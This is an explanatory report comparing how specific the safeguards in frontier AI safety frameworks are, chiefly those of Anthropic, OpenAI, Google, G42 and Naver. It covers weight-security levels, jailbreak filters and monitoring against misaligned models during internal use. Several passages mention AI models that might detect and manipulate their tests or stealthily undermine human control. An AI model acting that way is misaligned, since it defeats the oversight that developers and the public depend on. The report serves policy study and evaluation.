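# How specific are the safeguards required by Chinese, Gulf, Korean and US frontier AI safety frameworks?

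## What does a frontier safety framework promise, and what makes a promise specific?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it will assess and respond to severe risks from those models. "Frontier" means roughly as capable as the best models in existence. Most frameworks cover a few extreme risks: help in making biological or chemical weapons, help with large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. The US company Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, had listed twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

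Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so the documents' wording matters more than it did when they were purely voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

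### The if-then structure

A framework's core is a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will put certain protections in place. This lets a company commit to protections before the danger exists, without spending on them before its models need them.

The developer first defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability such as being able to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. It then tests whether any of its models has crossed the threshold. If one has, the developer must add stronger safeguards. If those safeguards are not ready or do not work well enough, it must delay the release, restrict it or stop training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, treats whether the remaining risk is acceptable as a separate threshold.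 Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether the model, with its safeguards on, is acceptable to deploy or train further.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each risk, High and Critical. In the passages that METR quotes, a model at High needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. After several days of tests on the forthcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

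"Could not rule out" is a common result. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic chose to apply the stricter safeguards anyway. A framework therefore needs a rule for doubtful results as well as a threshold. Without such a rule, it can remain unclear indefinitely whether a model has crossed the threshold.

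Developers also measure risk against different baselines. Some use a fixed date, and others use the tools already available. In the framework versions that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in June 2025, Anthropic made its initial assessments against the world of 2023, while Meta counted only "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, could not already produce. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not the other's. A baseline that moves with the available tools also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk, no single addition crosses a threshold, and the total keeps growing.

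### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and, according to GovAI, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic wrote the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones largely blank because it did not yet know what models several generations away would require. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind was the third company with a detailed policy before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

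That summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, took the idea beyond these three. Sixteen companies agreed to a voluntary text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework was to cover:

- the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, with an account of how it chose them;
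- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds, including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights";
- the process it would follow if a model met or exceeded a threshold;
- how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in checking any of this, if they do.

"In the extreme", signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

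Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. The two from the Gulf, the technology group G42 and the research centre Technology Innovation Institute, are both based in Abu Dhabi. South Korea's two were the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics. By the time the UK government updated the list on 7 February 2025, the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the US companies Nvidia and Magic had also joined (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twenty.

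The text left nearly everything that makes a promise specific, including the choice of thresholds and measures, to the companies. It did say that companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors such as their home governments, keep them in line with relevant international agreements, explain how they chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model had breached them. None of these conditions fixed where a threshold should lie or which safeguards it should trigger. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still showed all three Chinese signatories and the Technology Innovation Institute without a framework in late 2025. G42 and Naver had each published one, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. For China, a comparison as of that date therefore has to draw on other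 kinds of documents.

### What a developer owes at a threshold

A security control protects a model against theft or tampering. It chiefly protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A deployment mitigation stops users from getting dangerous help from a model in use, for example by training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, or checking who holds an account. "Safeguard" covers both. A halt condition states when training, release or internal use must stop and what allows it to resume. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

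Deployment mitigations depend on weight security. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own servers, between the user and the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without these protections and retrain it until it no longer refuses. This does not take great resources. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even perfect weight security, however, would not stop a paying customer from persuading the model to answer requests it normally refuses.

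RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has to resolve any concerns about dangerous abilities before release, because it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

A framework can be counted as including a safeguard even if it gives that safeguard only one sentence. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, all included deployment mitigations, eleven included security for model weights, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

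### RAND's five security levels

Weight security, at least, has a common scale. RAND defined five levels by the strength of the attacker a system should be able to resist, and listed minimum measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

- SL1 is for amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random. The measures are ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs.
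- SL2 is for professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The developer keeps weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a management system and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.
- SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer runs an insider-threat programme and two independent layers of security.
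- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. Here RAND no longer trusts software alone. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the number of independent layers rises to four.
- SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers.

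In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies. Work on it has continued, and a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. In July 2026 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scheme beyond weights, proposing five parallel levels for research ideas that an employee could give away in a short conversation.

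A promise to reach SL3 is an outcome standard, meaning that it states the result but not how to achieve it. RAND's list for SL3 names concrete controls that an outsider could look for. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what it takes to reach SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 list is enough against any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND offers its lists as information for security teams and doesn't claim that they are a complete standard. A company could therefore implement everything on the SL4 list without showing that it could keep out an intelligence agency.

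### Six questions for judging a requirement

The security levels answer one question about a requirement, namely which attacker it is meant for. A reader who wants to know how much a developer has really promised can put six:

1. Which measure does the requirement name? An outsider can look for encrypted weights or for a classifier, a program that screens what goes into and comes out of a model. Nobody can look for "appropriate safeguards".
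2. Which threshold triggers it? Without one, the developer decides case by case when the duty begins.
3. Which attacker or misuse must it withstand? A filter that stops a curious student may not stop a funded team.
4. What test shows that the developer has met it, and who runs the test?
5. By when must it be in place: before training, before release, or by a calendar date?
6. What follows if it is not?

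Few real commitments answer all six questions. One of Anthropic's better ones, now in the archive of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, shows where the gaps tend to be. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to find as many weaknesses in the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The test would be a report comparing the two sets of findings, and the target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

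The goal specifies the measure, the misuse, the test and the date. But no threshold triggers the duty, and the company wrote and judged the test itself. On the sixth question, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes roadmap goals as public targets against which the company will grade its own progress, not as "hard commitments", so if Anthropic had missed the date, the consequence would have been a poor grade in its own assessment.

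The verb in a commitment matters as much as the noun. "Will" binds the company, "should" recommends, and "may" leaves the choice open. "Expect" is a forecast, and a company can be wrong about a forecast without breaking its word. In a passage METR quotes, xAI's framework outlines procedures the company "may utilize". The same Anthropic policy uses several of these verbs on one page. For models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections. It also "expects" to meet a more demanding standard, but "cannot make guarantees". For more dangerous abilities, security roughly at RAND's SL4 appears only in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

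An invented requirement makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It might write any of the following:

- "We will put appropriate safeguards in place for models with dangerous biological abilities."
- "Before release, we will make sure that a person with basic scientific training cannot get working instructions for a known biological weapon from the model."
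- "Before release, we will run a classifier on every question and answer and block any that would help someone make a biological weapon."
- "Before release, we will run that classifier, and an outside team will spend 300 hours trying to get past it with ten questions fixed in advance. If the team gets a full answer to any of them, we will not release the model until we have repaired the classifier and it has passed a new test."

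The first version is a general pledge that is almost impossible to break, since the developer decides what is appropriate. The second is an outcome standard, which the developer can clearly fail, but an outsider has no agreed way to tell whether it has. The version with the classifier names a measure. It is easy to confirm that the classifier is in place, but one that misses half of what it should catch would still satisfy the wording. Only the last version answers all six questions.

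Even that version could be a bad safeguard. Three hundred hours may be too few against a patient attacker, and a fixed set of questions becomes outdated. According to RAND, an organisation can follow loose guidance and still be insecure, while a detailed list can draw attention away from the organisation's actual weak points. Specific wording makes a promise easier to check, but how much it improves safety is an empirical question.

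### The documents

Frameworks change quickly, so any quotation from one needs to give the version. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed the last of these as the newest in November. OpenAI has added a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but it still calls the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had been publishing and updating fuller frameworks, so a December 2025 entry in the table describes only what was in place that month.

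The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote the main Chinese framework as guidance for developers in general. Its companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers tests of current models and does not replace the framework. Chinese industry and standards bodies have issued further pledges and guidance.

| Issuer | Country | Document | Version and date | Kind |
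|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Company policy |
| OpenAI | US | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Company policy |
| OpenAI | US | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Company policy for legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, as of December 2025 | Company policy |
| Meta | US | Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
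| Microsoft | US | Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
| Amazon | US | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
| xAI | US | Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
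| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | On-device AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Company policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, July 2025 | Guidance for developers |
| Twenty companies, through the UK and South Korean governments | International | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024; signatories added 7 February 2025 | Joint pledge |

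## Which security controls and deployment mitigations do US frameworks name?

US frameworks differ in what they specify. OpenAI lists the security practices it requires but doesn't say which attacker they must withstand, while Google names the attacker but doesn't specify the practices. Anthropic describes its filters for weapons questions in some detail but says very little about how it protects its model weights. Amazon names encryption standards, and Nvidia uses only general wording.

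Google replaced version 3.0 of its framework with version 3.1 in April 2026. For Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the comparison uses the versions current in December 2025.

### Protecting the weights

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Once a model reaches High in any of them, OpenAI "will require" security practices of six kinds:

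- threat modelling, meaning an account of who might attack and how, which internal and external assessors check regularly;
- layered defences, including separated networks, isolated workloads, encrypted data and hardware-backed security;
- access limits, so that staff reach only what their jobs require, through multifactor authentication and managed devices;
- secure development, with automated code analysis, penetration tests and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure;
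- daily operations, with on-call staff around the clock, consistent patching and simulated attacks;
- audits by outside firms, with a public summary of the findings.

An auditor could look for most of the controls OpenAI lists, but OpenAI doesn't say how strong the "external and internal adversaries" it mentions might be. It relies on general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which companies in many industries use, and the list doesn't mention model weights by name. Multifactor authentication and access logs already belong to RAND's lowest security level, SL1, and a reader can't tell from the remaining items whether the list as a whole amounts to SL2 or SL3.

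OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document for its legal duties, is more specific about protecting model weights. It describes encrypting them in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. OpenAI also limits how fast anyone can query unreleased model parameters through an interface. It screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

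No threshold triggers these named measures. The same document sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but ties no security control to any tier. Its list of measures is described as "non-exhaustive" and covers current practice, not commitments. Finding both a trigger and a measure for protecting model weights requires combining OpenAI's two frameworks.

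Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, starts from the attacker. For each dangerous ability Google defines a "critical capability level" and recommends a security level modelled on RAND's:

- level 2+ for models that could add to the expected harm, on a severe scale, from weapons of mass destruction, from cyberattacks or from large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour;
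- level 3 for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate;
- level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework adds Level 2+, which starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders, whom SL2 does not cover, and against well-resourced attackers outside governments. The extra measures "may include" insider-risk teams, background checks, a review of training data for signs of tampering, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Google adopts only RAND's goals and principles, and a footnote excludes RAND's concrete measures. Level 2+ therefore sets the outcome that security must achieve and lists measures only as examples.

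Google gives its reasons for each level, which few other developers do. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and it thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have modest resources and are unlikely to be expert thieves. This argument holds only if the people who steal the model are also the ones who use it. A more capable group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and Google itself warns that a leak could be "highly damaging". Level 2+ partly addresses this risk by adding protection against well-resourced groups.

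Google presents the levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It may accept less for its own models if it judges their existing security adequate, for example because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. It may also accept less if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't say who at Google makes these judgements.

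Of the three frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains the least about weight security. For models that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, the company promises to maintain "a number of noteworthy security controls". The policy doesn't name them, but links to an earlier announcement for the details.

The plan becomes more concrete only at the highest threshold, where AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. At that point, Anthropic promises to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. It also promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. An auditor could check for the logs, but the research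 projects may or may not lead to controls.

Amazon's framework is easier to check because it names encryption standards and hardware tokens, the physical keys that staff use to log in. Microsoft sorts models into risk tiers and gives examples of measures for them. The examples show what kind of protection Microsoft has in mind, but the company could drop any one of them without breaking its commitment. Meta promises to restrict access and to protect against theft as far as is "commercially practicable". Since Meta decides what is practicable, it could use this qualification to avoid any control that proves expensive. Nvidia makes a general pledge.

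### How Anthropic moved away from required controls

Anthropic's policy used to cover security in much more detail. The first version, published in September 2023, specified operational and technical safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced them with overall standards, which the company called "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

At the same time Anthropic published a long description of the controls it planned to use. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and only with a hardware key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. Their computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would put fake weights on its network as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for hidden surveillance devices. An auditor could have checked each of these controls, but Anthropic labelled the description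 "non-binding".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before a complete rewrite, required any model that could help a novice make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to meet the ASL-3 standards for security and deployment. Under the security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees and untargeted campaigns by states. The standard excluded both state programmes that singled out Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

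Version 2.2 also narrowed the protection against employees. The standard no longer covered those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, although they were the staff best placed to steal them. Anthropic argued, reasonably for this particular threat, that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on every question was more likely to cause this than theft.

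To keep out the remaining attackers, Anthropic expected to use encryption, an inventory of all its software, traps for intruders and independent testing by well-known experts. It also expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or related work. Frameworks rarely include numbers in their security provisions. The policy promised details on ASL-4, the standard for more dangerous models, in a future update.

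Anthropic's February 2026 update (version 3.0) dropped the idea of a required ASL-4 standard. Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and uses the safety levels only to describe protections it already has. A table replaces the standards, listing dangerous abilities, Anthropic's own plan for each, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is widest for novel weapons, where a model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that developers make such a team unlikely to succeed by jailbreaking or stealing the model, and it recommends security at roughly SL4 for this case. The company itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as those of ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting such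 threats early. It says it expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but does not say so for novel weapons.

In three of the four rows, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee a result, for a different reason each time. With known weapons, the attackers keep adapting; with misaligned systems, the models may become able to detect and manipulate the tests; and with automated AI research, the company says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI "unilaterally". The recommendations for automated AI research are also much stricter about insiders than version 2.2 was. Here too, Anthropic only recommends that developers be able to stop even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

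In exchange, the new policy requires more reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its safeguards and how well they work. It must then keep to that description or report any noteworthy change. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards were good enough. Readers may learn more about current safeguards from these reports than they would have under version 2.2, but the policy no longer sets a standard in advance that the next model must meet.

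The range of dangers also changed. Version 2.2 covered radiological and nuclear weapons and kept cyberattacks under "ongoing assessment" without a threshold. The table in version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons, whereas OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for cyberattacks.

### Keeping dangerous help from users

Anthropic's own plan is much more concrete about deployment. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which work from a written set of rules. Trusted users can get exemptions from these classifiers, under access controls. Anthropic also commits to simulated attacks, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and intelligence work on new threats.

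The comparison with an existing system sets a minimum standard for new filters, so Anthropic would break its commitment if a later filter performed clearly worse than the first. An outsider would struggle to prove this, though, because the policy doesn't specify which tests to use for the comparison. Version 2.2 similarly required simulated attacks to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, but Anthropic declined to set the number of hours, the attackers' level of access or the pass mark. It explained that a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how quickly the company detects and fixes a jailbreak.

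OpenAI has a method for setting pass marks for its safeguards. For each planned release, it first identifies the ways the model could lead to severe harm, then chooses safeguards against each. For every safeguard, it selects a way to measure how well the safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold", the score the safeguard has to reach.

The safeguards against malicious users have to support one of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. An appendix suggests measurements for each claim: how much effort skilled attackers need for each success, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, what share of harmful requests the monitors detect, or how many accounts a banned user can open undetected.

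Measuring each safeguard separately replaced what OpenAI called a "flawed approach". Under the old framework, the company repeated its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards switched on. The new method is an improvement because it shows which safeguard fails and how badly.

But the framework contains no actual thresholds. OpenAI sets them for each release and records the evidence in an internal Safeguards Report. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI publishes information about the safeguards, possibly summarized or redacted. It also says the appendix is not a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of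 assurance, and so did not consider the framework much of a commitment. The criticism holds as long as the thresholds stay out of the framework, because OpenAI can always set a threshold that the release will meet.

xAI does publish a pass mark. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning questions that it is supposed to refuse. That is an outcome standard with a number, and anyone who had the same set of questions could check it. Whether it is a demanding standard is another matter. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success. A user would then be more likely than not to get an answer within 14 attempts, and would have about a 90 percent chance within 45. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time. The result also depends heavily on which questions go into the test and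 whether the testers use jailbreaks.

Google specifies a procedure for models that reach a critical capability level. It develops safeguards, which "may include" training the model to refuse, monitoring, user identity checks, and rewards for reporting weaknesses. It tests them and estimates the remaining risk. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model to outsiders, and Google may revise the safety case later if incidents show that it was wrong.

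The procedure applies before external release and specifies what kind of evidence Google has to collect. It doesn't define how much remaining risk is "acceptable", and it identifies the deciding body only as the "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a risk assessment but no safety case.

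The deployment provisions in OpenAI's second framework are far more general than its security provisions. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". These duties are vaguer than those in the older Preparedness Framework, but they cover smaller disasters. The second framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

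### Use inside the company

Most of these measures control how the public can access and use a model. A developer's own staff often use a model long before its release, with fewer filters and access to sensitive systems. During this internal use, the main danger is harmful action by the model itself, more than misuse by an outsider.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment only for models that reach High in cybersecurity, and they must be in place before large-scale internal use. The suggested measures include human approval for the model's actions, a log that nobody can edit, and limits on access to the internet and to passwords. In one suggested test, testers may train a deliberately hostile model, and the monitors have to catch most of what it does. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only the security controls, although OpenAI's own researchers would be the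 first to use it.

Google requires deployment mitigations against misuse only for external release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. For models that accelerate AI research, its deployment mitigations also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating that research or building the company's security systems. A separate, lower threshold applies when a model is stealthy enough and understands its own situation well enough that Google can't rule out it undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable.

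### The level that OpenAI left blank

OpenAI's framework names no controls for Critical, the upper of its two thresholds, but requires development to halt until the company has specified some. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

Astra seems to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity before OpenAI's framework specified safeguards for that level. The August tests had left the model's classification open, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it was Critical. Two days later the company released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI had specified safeguards by then, but in a series of announcements rather than in the framework.

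Those announcements are quite specific. On 7 August OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added more detail on 18 August. Any program that runs model-written code now needs stronger isolation, and OpenAI designed its networks so that one successful break-in does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal systems.

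The most detailed rule is OpenAI's monitoring requirement. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

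This rule is more specific than anything in the Preparedness Framework because it includes a trigger, a measure, a time limit and a consequence. It is also easier to change, because OpenAI describes it as the "current implementation" and so could relax it without amending the framework.

OpenAI announced in the same August post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. A new Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared, so version 2, with its blank at Critical, is still the current text.

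### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three leading developers provide for the case where a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with less protection. They reason that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if users can get the same help elsewhere. The conditions they attach to this provision affect how firm every other provision is.

OpenAI may lower its requirements only after it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened and found that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google's conditions are looser. When it estimates the remaining risk from misuse, it may take into account that a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. For weight security, it only has to match what others do. Google doesn't promise to announce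 when it relies on such a comparison.

Anthropic also allows the comparison, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report has to explain it, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. Under another clause, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

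### Ranking the documents

The three leading developers share nearly the same threshold for biological attacks. A model meets it if it could help people with little expertise or few resources carry one out. The six questions have different answers for each developer.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which measure? | Classifiers, access controls, simulated attacks and bug bounties; security controls not named | Six groups of security practices; deployment measures as examples | Examples only |
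| Which threshold? | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Which attacker? | Individuals and small teams, in the recommendations | No strength given | For security, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| What test, and who runs it? | No pass mark; the company reports on itself, with outside review in some cases | A pass mark for each safeguard, set and judged internally | A safety case, judged internally |
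| By when? | Already in place | Security during development, the rest before external release | Before external release |
| What if it is not met? | Anthropic reports the change | No release | No release, unless Google judges the risk acceptable on other grounds |

OpenAI gives the fullest answer on measures and deadlines, and Google on the attacker. None of the three publishes a pass mark. If named measures count for most, outcome standards for less and general pledges for least, the order for all the US documents is roughly this:

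| Document | Most specific provision | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Six groups of security practices, required at High | Named measures for security; a method without numbers for deployment |
| Amazon | Encryption standards and hardware tokens | Named measures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Classifiers at least as robust as an existing system | Named measures for deployment; close to a general pledge for security |
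| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Encrypted weights, approval by several people | Named measures for security, without a threshold; a general pledge for deployment |
| Microsoft | Examples of measures for its risk tiers | Named measures, but only as examples |
| Google, version 3.1 | A security level for each critical capability level | Outcome standard, with exceptions |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Outcome standard |
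| Meta | Restricted access | A named measure, with theft protection only as far as "commercially practicable" |
| Nvidia | None | General pledge |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A reader who cares most about whether a promise can be tested would move xAI up, since it is the only one of these developers with a numerical pass mark for its safeguards, and one who cares most about espionage would move Google up and OpenAI down. The gap between the top and the bottom is harder to dispute, because an auditor could spend weeks checking OpenAI's list but would find almost nothing to check in Nvidia's text. Whether a foreign framework looks vague beside the US ones therefore depends a good deal on which US framework it is compared with.

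## What do the Emirati and Korean frameworks require?

The framework from the Emirati company G42 follows the same plan as those of the leading US developers, in which dangerous abilities trigger set levels of protection. The 2024 framework from the Korean company Naver was looser. It sorted AI systems by their purpose and by how much protection each one needed. Naver's second version, published in July 2026, is much less specific about severe risks. It is about consumer services and no longer mentions weapons or loss of control.

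### G42's two thresholds

According to G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company developed its framework with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, and presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025. G42 began with a longer list of dangerous abilities. With its two advisers it narrowed the list according to how much harm each ability could do and how feasible it was to measure. Two abilities remained, and each has one threshold:

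- Biological threats: the model enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. A model also crosses this threshold if it helps design novel biological weapons that could do substantially more damage.
- Offensive cybersecurity: the model automates powerful attacks, on secured or unsecured targets, in a way that could cause "critical damage".

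G42's biological threshold covers both known and novel weapons, which Anthropic treats separately. G42 therefore requires the same protections for a model that helps a beginner copy a known weapon as for one that helps experts invent a worse one.

G42 plans to test for these abilities in two stages. The first uses public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. The second uses deeper tests, which compare a model's answers about weapons development with those of experts and measure whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. In a laboratory trial, people would carry out realistic but harmless experiments with and without the model. G42 also plans to test specialised models trained on DNA, proteins and molecules.

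None of these tests has a published score at which a model crosses the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which quotes much of G42's text, raises this objection to every evaluation on the list. SaferAI researchers wrote that study, so they were partly assessing work their organisation had helped to shape. Without such a score, G42 would have to decide for itself what an ambiguous result meant, as Anthropic did with its biology tests.

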